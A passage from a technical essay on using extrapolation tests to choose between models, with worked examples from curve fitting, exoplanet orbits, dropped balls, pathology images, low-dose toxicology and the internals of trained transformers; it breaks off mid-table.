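Suppose a modeller adopts T₉ and then finds that it fails on [π, 3π]. If the test readings are sound, T₉ is wrong there, but the failure doesn't identify the right function or even rule out polynomials of degree 9. If the modeller refits all the coefficients to exact sine values on [−π, 3π], the new polynomial stays within 0.007 of the sine, which is as close as T₉ came on the original window. The test has rejected one set of coefficients, and the refitted polynomial will also fail beyond 3π.

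A model of the right form can also fail outside its training range. If the true function is sin(x), a fitted model of sin(0.99x) fails far from zero, but changing its one coefficient by about 1% corrects it everywhere. Refitting on wider and wider ranges helps distinguish this error from a wrong form, because the fitted frequency settles near 1, while a polynomial needs new coefficients each time.

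Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science, argued that when a prediction fails, either the hypothesis or one of the many other assumptions behind the prediction must be wrong, such as an assumption about how the instruments work. The failure doesn't show which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two planets. When Newton's mechanics mispredicted the orbit of Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and attributed the error to an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the orbit.

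The other assumptions in an extrapolation test include that the instrument is still accurate at the new inputs and that the system has not changed. A force sensor that saturates under heavy loads would make a correct model of a spring appear to fail.

### What a pass implies

Passing an extrapolation test rules out rival functions that differ from the truth on the tested range by enough for the test to detect. It does not rule out any function that agrees with the truth on both the training window and the tested range. The table compares three functions that are almost identical on the window [−π, π]: the sine, T₉, and a "cut-off sine" that is zero outside the window.

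| x | Sine | T₉ | Cut-off sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.76 | −0.66 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.96 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.90 | 0 |

With noise of 0.1, a reading near 0 at x = 2π rules out T₉ but can't distinguish the sine from the cut-off sine. A reading near −0.96 at x = 5 rules out both T₉ and the cut-off sine. If the reading at x = 5 is near zero, the sine is wrong, but the modeller can't tell which of the other two is right.

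Duhem used an experiment on light to argue that eliminating one theory does not prove another. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault found that light travels faster in air. Duhem argued that this result counted against the particle theory's assumptions as a whole, not necessarily against the idea that light consists of particles. Even if it had refuted that idea, light might be neither a stream of particles nor a wave in a medium.

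*ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation-finding programs, warns that test data from outside the training range can fail to distinguish between models. It avoids this problem by scoring programs on whether they recover a known equation, but a scientist studying a new system has no such equation to compare with.

### A strip just outside the window

The in-window bound puts a ceiling on how often any method can choose correctly between two known functions. Aguilar and colleagues prove a companion result for a *strip*, a short interval that starts at the edge of the window. If the strip contains m readings with noise σ, and the root-mean-square gap between the functions at those inputs is g, then

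t = √m · g / σ,

and the least-squares comparison picks the right function with probability exactly Φ(t/2).

For the sine and T₉, 200 readings from the window with noise of 0.1 allow a success rate of at most 54.5%. If the modeller spreads the same number of readings evenly over [π, 1.1π], a strip 5% as wide as the window, the gap rises from 0.0016 to 0.0128 and the success rate to 82%. Reaching 95% takes about 660 readings on this strip, compared with 42,300 in the window. Further out, the number falls quickly:

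| Location of all readings | Gap | Readings for 95% success at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = π | 0.0069 | 2,260 |
| x = 3.5 | 0.022 | 216 |
| x = 4 | 0.095 | 12 |
| x = 4.5 | 0.34 | 1 |

Aguilar and colleagues also give a rule for the width of the strip. Suppose the gap at a distance u past the edge is at least r·u, where r is the *divergence rate*. The average of (r·u)² over a strip of width w is r²w²/3, so the root-mean-square gap on the strip is at least r·w/√3. It is therefore at least as large as ε, the gap inside the window, whenever

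w ≥ √3 · ε / r.

No smaller width guarantees this for every pair of functions. The limiting case is two functions that are equal up to the edge, after which the gap between them grows linearly.

The gap between the sine and T₉ grows at a rate of about 0.024 at π, so the rule gives a width of 0.12, or about 2% of the window. A smaller width would be enough for this pair, because the gap at π is already four times ε.

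However, Aguilar and colleagues say that the rule does not guarantee detection with a finite sample. A strip that only just satisfies it may have a gap no larger than the one in the window, so each reading there may be no more informative than a reading from the window.

### The selection experiment

Aguilar and colleagues tested whether a strip helps in practice by returning to the experiment in which cross-validation picked the sine–cosine model over two polynomials and a straight line in 81.3% of 300 selections. They fitted the same four models to the same 200 readings from [−π, 0], but chose the one with the smallest error on new readings from just outside that range. This method selected the sine–cosine model every time.

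The comparison favored the strip, which covered [0, π] and was therefore as wide as the training window. Its 100 readings were also extra data that cross-validation did not have. Extra readings from inside the training window would have helped very little, though, because the sine and the best degree-7 polynomial are nearly identical there.

A more serious weakness is that the test would probably have chosen the sine–cosine model even if a polynomial had generated the data. With noise of 0.01, 200 readings from the window determine the coefficients of a degree-7 polynomial so poorly that errors in them alone typically put the fitted polynomial off by about 135 at x = π. The degree-7 polynomial that best matches the sine on the window differs from it by only about 3.6 at that point. If this polynomial had produced the readings, the sine–cosine model would have missed by about 3.6 and the fitted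 polynomial by about 135.

The modeller can learn more from the strip by refitting every candidate to all 300 readings. If the polynomial were true, the sine–cosine model could not fit the strip, and the modeller would discard it. If the sine were true, a refitted degree-7 polynomial would still differ from it by a root-mean-square gap of only about 0.0002 on [−π, π], which is too small to detect with 300 readings and noise of 0.01. The new readings can therefore rule out the sine but not the whole class of degree-7 polynomials.

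### How thin the strip can be

Aguilar and colleagues repeated the experiment with narrower strips, fewer readings and different noise levels, for 144 combinations in all. They counted a selection as correct if the selected candidate had the lowest error on [π, 3π]. The table shows some results for a noise level of 0.01.

| Strip width | Share of window | Correct, 10 readings | Correct, 25 readings | Correct, 100 readings |
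|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 56.7% | 67.7% | 66.0% |
| 0.08 | 2.5% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 78.0% |
| 0.16 | 5.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.32 | 10.2% | 91.0% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| 0.64 | 20.4% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The width rule gives a minimum strip width of about 0.017 for the degree-7 polynomial. At a width of 0.02, selection by the strip did clearly worse than cross-validation's 81.3%. The first width tested that beat cross-validation was 0.16, which is about 5% of the window and more than nine times the minimum. Even at that width, 10 readings were too few to beat cross-validation, and 25 readings beat it by less than half a percentage point.

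The ratio t predicted success much better than width alone. Aguilar and colleagues calculated t from the gap on the strip between the fitted versions of the best candidate and its closest competitor. The selection rule beat cross-validation in all 71 combinations with a t of at least 6, but in only 4 of the 73 with a smaller t. An ideal test between two known functions would need a t of only about 1.8 to be right 81.3% of the time. The selection rule needs a larger t because it compares four fitted models by a cruder measure.

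A modeller can use the same ratio to plan a test, because the gap between two fitted curves is known before any new readings are taken. If the two fits differ by 0.02 on the planned strip and the noise is 0.01, reaching a t of 6 takes nine readings. However, the threshold of 6 comes from one experiment, and a large gap may only mean that one of the fits has poorly determined coefficients.

### Placing readings where rivals differ most

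Statisticians worked on this problem long before machine learning researchers did. According to *Robust Discrimination Designs*, Hunter and Reiner proposed a method in 1965 in which the experimenter fits both models to the data so far, takes the next reading where the two fitted curves differ most, and repeats.

Refitting complicates the choice, because a rival with adjustable coefficients can adapt to readings that would have refuted it. Atkinson and Fedorov dealt with this in 1975 with a criterion now called *T-optimality*. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, describe it as follows. The experimenter assumes that one model, f(x), is true, and the rival g(x, θ) has adjustable coefficients θ. For any planned set of inputs, let

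D = the smallest value, over all θ, of the average of [f(x) − g(x, θ)]².

D is the misfit that remains after the rival is fitted to f as closely as possible. The best design makes D as large as possible. Dette and Titoff prove that finding this design amounts to finding the version of the rival that stays closest to f over the whole permitted range. The best design then takes every reading at an input where the gap between f and that version is largest.

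Suppose the sine is true, T₉ is its only rival, and the experimenter can measure anywhere between 0 and 4 with noise of 0.1. The two curves differ most at x = 4, where 12 readings are enough to distinguish them with 95% success.

If the rival is a·T₉(x) with a adjustable, readings at x = 4 alone can't distinguish it from the sine, because a = 1.144 makes the two equal there. The version that stays closest to the sine from 0 to 4 has a = 1.057, and its largest gap is 0.057, at both π/2 and 4. Raising a would widen the gap at π/2 and narrow it at 4. The best design balances these effects by placing about 40% of the readings at π/2 and 60% at 4. Telling the sine from this version with 95% success takes about 33 readings, 13 at π/2 and 20 at 4, which is nearly three times as many as when a is fixed at 1.

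The gap between the sine and T₉ keeps growing with x, so the criterion would always put readings as far out as the experimenter allows. The limit of 4 matters because, farther out, the instrument may be unreliable and small errors in a good model's coefficients may make its form look wrong.

These designs also depend on the coefficients of the model assumed to be true, which the experimenter usually doesn't know. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) derives designs that allow for this uncertainty. Dette and Titoff point out that when one model extends the other, T-optimal designs usually have too few distinct inputs to estimate all of the larger model's coefficients.

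A design aimed at one rival can have almost no power to detect others. In the example above, all the readings are at π/2 and 4, so a straight line through the sine's values at those two points would pass the test as well as the sine itself. This is a form of Duhem's objection to crucial experiments. Taking a few readings at other inputs would catch such rivals, but would make the test less efficient against a·T₉.

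### Designing inputs for systems that change over time

An experimenter often can't set the state of a dynamical system directly but can apply an input that drives it to new states. *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea behind T-optimality to this case. The method fits two models to the existing data and calculates the input that makes their predictions differ most. The experimenter applies that input, refits both models to the response and repeats. The procedure stops when a model predicts well and its coefficients have settled. If both models meet this standard, the method selects the simpler one.

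They tried it on models of opsins, light-sensitive proteins that let current through a cell membrane. The models give the protein three, four or six possible states. In a simulation where the three-state model was true, the four-state model matched the response to a standard pulse of light just as well as the three-state model did. The three-state model predicted the response to the designed light signal better.

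In another set of simulations, a model's score depended heavily on which rival the test inputs were designed to separate it from. The true model had four states. A six-state model had an average error of 0.28 on inputs designed to separate it from a three-state model, close to the true model's errors of about 0.23 in its own comparisons. On inputs designed to separate the six-state model from the true one, its average error was 1.04, although this figure varied widely between runs.

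In a laboratory test on mammalian cells, the four-state model predicted the current better than either alternative. Nobody knows the true mechanism in these cells, so the result ranks the three models but doesn't establish that any of them is right. Equation-finding programs have begun to use similar methods. *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data* (2026) describes recent work that combines symbolic regression with *active learning*, in which the program selects new measurements that help distinguish its candidate equations.

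### SINDy's error outside the window

Aguilar and colleagues propose another measure for when there are too many feature maps to test each one fully. They apply each map to the training data, fit SINDy to the result, and calculate the squared error of the resulting equation outside the window. They scale this *residual* so that an equation with no terms scores 1.

The main test used eight functions and several maps for each, 35 pairs in all. Before the analysis, Aguilar and colleagues labelled each map as right or wrong for its function. The residual separated the two groups perfectly: it was at most 0.00004 for the 12 right pairs and at least 0.096 for the 23 wrong ones. The rank correlation they report between the residual and the labels is 0.82 because the labels have only two values, and perfect separation of 12 pairs from 23 gives that figure.

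This success is less impressive than it looks, because SINDy's library can express the function's derivative exactly in most of the maps labelled right, and an exactly right equation should have almost no error anywhere. The pairs also aren't independent because they share functions and maps, so Aguilar and colleagues call their p-value nominal.

One of the labels is questionable. The derivative of sin 2x is 2(cos²x − sin²x), which a library of squares and products of sin x and cos x can express. Aguilar and colleagues labelled this map "wrong", and its residual was 0.096, though they acknowledge the discrepancy. The map was adequate but SINDy did not find the exact equation, so a high residual doesn't always mean that the map is at fault.

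The measure also fails to rank maps when no library contains the answer. For tanh(5 sin x · cos 2x), the four residuals were 0.19, 0.52, 1.00 and 1.00. They correctly show that none of the equations is exact, but Aguilar and colleagues don't use their order to choose the best map. Errors were almost the same inside and outside the window, so the training data would have revealed this problem anyway.

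For the sine with powers of x up to the ninth, by contrast, the residual was about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ inside the window and 37,000 outside. No measure based on the training data could have detected this failure. The residual detects it only because it uses correct values or derivatives from outside the window. It is therefore an extrapolation test itself, and a modeller without measurements outside the window can't calculate it.

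## Extrapolation tests on measured data

In a synthetic test, the experimenter can calculate the right answer at any input. With measured data, the experimenter can only check a prediction against another measurement, which has its own errors and may not exist where the candidate functions disagree.

### Planets beyond half an astronomical unit

Kepler's third law relates the time T that a planet takes to orbit its star to its distance a from the star and the star's mass M. With T in years, a in astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun) and M in solar masses, the law is

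T = a^1.5 · M^−0.5.

Taking logarithms turns it into a weighted sum, log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M. (Strictly, a is the semi-major axis, half the longest diameter of the elliptical orbit.)

Aguilar and colleagues tested models on 2,362 exoplanets from a copy of the NASA Exoplanet Archive. They trained the models on the 1,881 planets within 0.5 AU of their star and predicted the periods of the 481 planets between 0.5 and 20 AU. Least squares on the logarithms gave exponents of 1.493 for distance and −0.493 for stellar mass. The small error in the distance exponent changes a prediction at 20 AU by only about 2% relative to one at 1 AU.

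| Inputs | Model | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| log a, log M | SINDy | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| log a, log M | Least squares | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| log a, log M | TabPFN | 4.3% | 27.6% |
| log a, log M | Tanh network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| a, M | Tanh network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| a, M | TabPFN | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| log a, M | TabPFN | 4.4% | 20.8% |
| a, log M | TabPFN | 4.4% | 7,188% |
| log a, M | SINDy | 5.3% | over 9,999% |

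TabPFN's error inside the training range was 4.4% with each of three sets of inputs, but its error outside that range varied from 20.8% to 7,188%. The tanh network failed even with the right inputs, as it did on the synthetic power law.

SINDy's error was lower outside the range than inside, partly because of how Aguilar and colleagues measured it. They divided the average error by the average period, so the planets with the longest periods dominate the score. For a star like the Sun, a 2% error at 10 AU is 231 days, which counts as much as a 63% error at 1 AU. A model could predict badly just outside the training range and still get a good score.

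Measured data also contain variables that partly stand in for one another. When Aguilar and colleagues replaced the star's mass with another variable, the least-squares error outside the training range was 16.3% with radius and 17.3% with temperature, compared with 21.2% for distance alone. Heavier stars tend to be larger and hotter, so radius and temperature both carry some information about mass. A modeller without mass data could easily conclude that temperature directly affects a planet's period.

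### Where the distances come from

The planet test is partly circular if astronomers used Kepler's third law to calculate the distances. In that case, a model that predicts T from a and M can succeed just by reversing their calculation.

This is a serious possibility because most known planets were found by *transits*, small dips in a star's brightness as a planet passes in front of it. *The NASA Exoplanet Archive and Exoplanet Follow-up Observing Program* (Christiansen, McElroy and colleagues, 2025) counts 5,811 confirmed planets in December 2024. Over 3,900 of them came from Kepler, K2 and TESS, NASA missions that search for transits. The time between dips gives a planet's period directly, but not its distance from the star. An astronomer can estimate the distance from the length of the dip and the star's radius, or calculate it from the period and the star's mass using Kepler's law. MAST,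 an archive of space-telescope data, describes the distances in its table of candidate planets from the Kepler mission as "based on Kepler 3rd law".

Aguilar and colleagues used a different table, and its documentation doesn't show how many of the distances were calculated with Kepler's law. According to the NASA Exoplanet Archive's *About the Planetary Systems Composite Planet Data Table*, the archive calculates only missing radii, masses, densities and stellar luminosities. It takes distances from published papers, whose authors may have used Kepler's law. The archive lists the paper behind each distance but not the method, so getting an exact count would mean checking the papers. Most of the distances were probably calculated this way, because so many of the planets were found by transits.

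The scatter of about 4% in the training data does not show that the distances are independent measurements. The archive's composite table can combine a distance from one paper with a stellar mass from another. If the two papers' masses differ by 8%, the period calculated from the table will be off by about 4%, even if the values within each paper satisfy Kepler's law exactly.

This objection does not affect the comparison between models. SINDy on logarithms continued the relationship among the three columns to larger distances and the tanh network did not, whether that relationship came from measurements or from an astronomer's formula. But the result is weak evidence that SINDy could have discovered Kepler's law from observations, because some of the values may have been calculated using the law.

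The solar system is a cleaner test of the distance exponent, because Kepler worked out the planets' relative distances by geometry before he found the law. Jupiter is 5.20 AU from the Sun and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. Scaling from Earth's orbit, an exponent of 1.5 gives 11.87 years and the fitted 1.493 gives 11.73. The planets cannot test the mass exponent, because they all orbit the same star.

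### Balls dropped from a bridge

de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, worked with measurements that did not depend on the law in question. In 2013, experimenters dropped balls twice each from a bridge in Vancouver, about 35 metres up, and filmed them with a hand-held iPad at 15 frames per second. After excluding a bowling ball with corrupted readings, de Silva and colleagues had ten balls and an average of about 49 height readings per drop.

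Gravity alone would give every ball a downward acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. Air resistance, or *drag*, reduces it. In the textbook formula, drag is

½ · ρ · s² · A · C,

where ρ is the density of the air, s the ball's speed, A its cross-sectional area and C a drag coefficient. The coefficient itself changes with speed, and it falls sharply at a point called the drag crisis, when the air flow close to the ball becomes turbulent.

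de Silva and colleagues gave SINDy a library of products of height and speed up to degree three. When they fitted each ball separately, most of the equations included a false dependence on height, and two contained only a constant acceleration. They then required all ten balls to use the same terms, though with different coefficients, and deleted any term whose coefficients averaged less than 0.15 in size. This left a constant and a term proportional to speed. The table gives some of the resulting equations for downward acceleration, where a minus sign means that the air slows the ball.

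| Ball | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 9.34 + 0.05s | 9.44 − 0.03s |
| Baseball | 8.51 + 0.14s | 7.56 + 0.14s |
| Tennis ball | 9.08 − 0.13s | 8.64 − 0.12s |
| Green basketball | 7.36 + 0.10s | 8.05 + 0.02s |
| Whiffle ball (hollow, with slits) | 9.81 − 0.56s | 9.79 − 0.48s |

SINDy detected drag clearly for the light whiffle balls. In seven of the twenty drops, it gave drag the wrong sign. In the first baseball equation, for example, the acceleration rises from 8.5 to 12.2 at the ball's top speed, as if the air were pulling the ball down. The constant is too low and the speed term too high, and the two errors partly cancel over the drop. De Silva and colleagues explain that the effect of drag on such balls was not much larger than the likely measurement error. SINDy also needs the acceleration, and differentiating the heights twice to get it amplifies their noise.

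No one could tell from the readings that drag grows with the square of speed, even though most were taken at speeds where it roughly does. More readings might not have helped, because when de Silva and colleagues simulated balls with a realistic drag force, SINDy never found the squared term, however many readings they supplied. The realistic force includes ratios that a polynomial library can't express.

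They also compared four kinds of equation:

1. constant acceleration
2. constant acceleration and a term in speed
3. constant acceleration, a term in speed and a term in speed squared
4. a longer equation that SINDy produced with a low threshold

Each equation was trained on one drop, then used to predict the same ball's height 2.8 seconds into its other drop. Adding the speed term reduced the error considerably, adding the speed-squared term made little difference, and the long equations did slightly worse. This test used new data, but the speeds were similar to those in training, so it was mostly interpolation.

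To see how the equations extrapolate, de Silva and colleagues ran them forward to 15 seconds, roughly five times the duration of a drop. The forecasts clearly separated after six or seven seconds, and the long equation for the golf ball sent the ball downwards without limit. The other three golf-ball forecasts agreed fairly well. De Silva and colleagues suggest this may mean that a golf ball's path is easier to predict than a whiffle ball's.

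The agreement between the forecasts is probably misleading. They agree because all three equations were fitted to a drop too short to show much drag, and so contain almost none for this ball. The equation from the second drop predicts that a golf ball would keep accelerating towards 315 metres per second and fall about 920 metres in 15 seconds. The textbook formula, with a drag coefficient between 0.25 and 0.5, gives a top speed of 31 to 44 metres per second and a fall of roughly 400 to 520 metres in the same time.

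No readings exist beyond the first few seconds, so nobody can score these forecasts directly. In this case, established physics can be used in place of the missing measurements. A taller drop would provide later readings, ideally lasting long enough for the balls to stop accelerating.

### Slides from an unseen hospital

For the planets and the balls, the model can be compared with a known law. No known formula turns an image of tissue into a diagnosis, so a test on images can only score the model's answers.

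Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals. Aguilar and colleagues used a version cut into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to tell patches with tumour from normal ones, using 60,000 patches from three hospitals. The outside test used 20,000 patches from a fourth hospital. The hospitals stain their tissue differently, so the same kind of tissue can have different colours.

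The score is the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that the network rates a random tumour patch as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each value in the table is an average over five training runs.

| Treatment of the images | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.754 |
| Stain correction | 0.996 | 0.984 |
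| Standardised colour channels | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Random colour changes during training | 0.995 | 0.969 |
| One fixed colour change for all images | 0.998 | 0.631 |

The stain correction relies on the Beer–Lambert law, which says that the logarithm of the light passing through a slide falls in proportion to the amount of each dye. This lets a program estimate the colours of the dyes in a patch, calculate how much of each dye every pixel contains, and redraw the patch using reference colours. Aguilar and colleagues took the reference colours from a single training patch. The correction reduced the unseen hospital's colour difference from 3.0 to 0.4 standard deviations of the training data, which brought its images into the range on which the network had trained.

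With a map based on dye physics, the network classified 94.1% of the unseen hospital's patches correctly, up from 68% without treatment. This fits the proposed explanation that the network fails because of the stain and that the map corrects the problem. But standardising the colour channels, which subtracts each channel's average from the patch and divides by the channel's spread, also gave 94.1% without using any information about dyes.

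The experiment therefore supports only the broader conclusion that the network needed some adjustment that adapts to each image. The fixed colour change altered every hospital's colours equally and made the result worse, which also supports this conclusion. Aguilar and colleagues accept that per-image adaptation separated success from failure, but still list dye absorption among the mechanisms their tests confirmed. This test can't confirm it, because a method that ignores dye absorption also passes.

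Patches with unusual mixtures of tissue might help distinguish between the two accounts. A patch packed with cell nuclei is darker and more purple than average for a biological reason. Standardising its channels would remove some of that difference, while the stain correction should preserve more of it.

Scores from the training hospitals would have misled a modeller about performance at the unseen hospital. The two treatments with the highest AUC at the training hospitals had the lowest AUC at the unseen one. The five training runs without treatment also scored almost the same at the training hospitals (standard deviation 0.0001) but varied by 0.059 at the unseen hospital.

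All of these results come from one unseen hospital. Repeating the training shows how much the outcome depends on the network's random starting weights, but not how much it would vary between hospitals. In the synthetic tests, the test region outside the training range was a stated interval that the experimenter could sample as densely as needed. There is no such interval for hospitals, and another hospital might differ in its scanners or patients as well as its stains.

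### Doses too low to test

In toxicology, the doses that matter most may be impossible to test. Toxicologists often give groups of about 50 animals doses high enough to cause tumours in many of them, but regulators may need to know the risk at a dose a thousand times lower.

An invented example shows how much then depends on the choice of curve. Suppose that a chemical causes tumours in 50% of animals at the highest dose, 20% at half that dose and none without the chemical. Let d be the dose as a fraction of the highest one. Four standard types of curve pass exactly through these points:

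- multistage: 1 − exp(−0.199d − 0.494d²)
- Weibull: 1 − exp(−0.693d^1.635)
- log-logistic: d²/(1 + d²)
- log-probit: Φ(2.80 · log₁₀ d), where Φ is the bell-curve probability from the testing bound

| Curve | Risk at d = 0.25 | Expected tumours in 50 animals | Risk at d = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistage | 7.8% | 3.9 | 200 per million |
| Weibull | 6.9% | 3.5 | 8.6 per million |
| Log-logistic | 5.9% | 2.9 | 1 per million |
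| Log-probit | 4.6% | 2.3 | effectively zero |

A third group of 50 animals at a quarter of the highest dose would not distinguish the curves, because chance typically changes the count by one or two tumours. At a thousandth of the highest dose, the predictions differ by a factor of 200 even if the log-probit curve is excluded.

A direct test at that dose is not feasible. If 5% of animals develop the same tumour without the chemical, an experimenter would need about 26 million animals in each of two groups to detect an extra risk of 200 per million with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a smaller risk would take even more animals.

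Testing somewhat lower doses would help only in part, like taking readings just outside a training window. At a tenth of the highest dose, the multistage curve predicts a risk of 2.5% and the log-probit curve 0.3%, and a test on a few hundred animals could distinguish them if there were no background tumours. But even if the log-logistic curve passed that test, its predictions at much lower doses could still be wrong. Adding 0.01d to it would change the risk by at most one percentage point at any tested dose, but would raise the risk at d = 0.001 from 1 to 11 per million.

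Regulators therefore don't rely on the best-fitting curve at very low doses. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2005 guidelines for carcinogens, assessors use a fitted curve only to find a *point of departure*, a dose near the low end of the tested range with a small but measurable risk. They usually take a lower confidence limit on that dose to allow for sampling error. How they assess lower doses depends on how they think the chemical causes cancer.

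If the chemical damages DNA directly, or if nobody knows how it acts, assessors by default draw a straight line from the point of departure to zero. In the example, all four curves reach a 10% risk at a dose between 0.30 and 0.35. A straight line from there gives a risk of 290 to 330 per million at d = 0.001, whichever curve the assessor used. The default is meant to be cautious, and this estimate is higher than any of the four curves predicts. The line would still underestimate the risk if the true curve rose steeply at low doses and then flattened.

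If there is good evidence that low doses are harmless, assessors can instead divide the point of departure by safety factors, commonly 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. That would make a dose of about 0.003 acceptable, so d = 0.001 would pass. Under the straight line, the risk at d = 0.001 would exceed the range of 1 to 100 per million that the agency often uses as a target for lifetime cancer risk.

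The tumour counts are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on evidence about how the chemical acts, such as laboratory tests for DNA damage, and on a policy for when that evidence is missing.

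## What extrapolation tests show about mechanisms inside trained networks

An extrapolation test compares outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about the computation inside a network. Someone who says that two networks are "the same", or that a network "has learned Newton's law", could mean any of three things:

- The outputs agree on the inputs tested. A test establishes this directly.
- The outputs agree on every possible input, so the function is the same. A test can establish this only when there are few enough inputs to try them all. Otherwise it takes a proof or further assumptions.
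- The internal steps are the same. Outputs can rule out some sequences of steps, but choosing among the rest takes evidence from inside the network.

### Equal scores, different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned (further trained) 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, MNLI. They then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that measures how well a model handles syntax. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies.

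All the copies started from the same pretrained network and, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains, differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the random batching of the training examples. Some copies learned to use syntax, while others treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. Earlier work cited in that paper sorted the copies by their weights instead of their behaviour and found essentially the same two groups. The variation between copies is another case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

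In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. They chose training data that two rules fitted perfectly. One rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. The training data contained no strings like "())(", which passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule.

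Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data. Li and colleagues also tested them on 1,000 strings that had equal counts but incorrect nesting. One cluster of models accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule would, and another rejected most. Models with two or three layers could end up in either cluster, depending on the training settings and the random seed.

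A small third cluster accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. These models could not have used that rule on the training data, where it gets half the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. But a single rule, "equal counts and an opening parenthesis first", would give the same answers on the training data and the test strings, so we can't tell from the outputs whether these models have one rule or two.

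### A transformer trained on orbits

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

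Their main test, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how the network generalizes from a little new information:

1. Create 100 small datasets. In each one, the output is a different linear function of the system's true state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Check whether the copies give similar outputs for orbits in similar states and different outputs for orbits in different states, as an "oracle" model that sees the true state does.

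The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the network could predict the force itself. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the others. Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used PySR to look for a formula that reproduced its predictions from the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. They ran this search on five random samples of predictions.

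| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. Each of the three varies by less than a factor of two whatever the masses are, whereas under Newton's law tripling the distance cuts the force to a ninth. When Vafa and colleagues applied the same procedure to an oracle that had the true state, PySR recovered the correct law all five times.

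They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, so all five came from the same function. The changing formulas show that PySR found no stable short description of that function. Together with the oracle's success, this is good evidence that the fine-tuned network did not follow Newton's law.

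The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so even a perfectly Newtonian network could not calculate the size of the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by labelling two points on every test orbit. In the solar-system test they rescaled the forces on each planet, which removes the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the masses. PySR's formula for that network, m₁·e^(−r), was still wrong, so missing masses can't explain the whole failure.

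A shortage of informative orbits cannot explain the result either. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) also analyses the circular orbit that fits both gravity and a spring, but the training data here contained ellipses of many sizes and shapes, with the star at a focus. A spring-like force would put the star at the centre of each ellipse.

Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such networks learn instead by studying the board game Othello. A transformer trained on records of games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Two such boards are observationally equivalent if the task is only to name a legal next move, but they could allow different moves later in the game.

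They also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions and the forces at ten of them, then asked for the remaining forces. The results were mostly poor. Those models could not run experiments, but *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests language models that can. In a simulated gravity world, Claude Opus 4.7 was allowed up to 16 rounds of experiments and returned an explicit law with a force proportional to 1/r. An explicit law is much easier to check in new conditions than a list of predictions, though it doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

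### Did the test destroy what it was looking for?

Fine-tuning changes the network, so it might itself cause a failure seen afterwards. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network, using a *linear probe*, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. The table gives their results for predicting force on 50 test sets from outside the training distribution.

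| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
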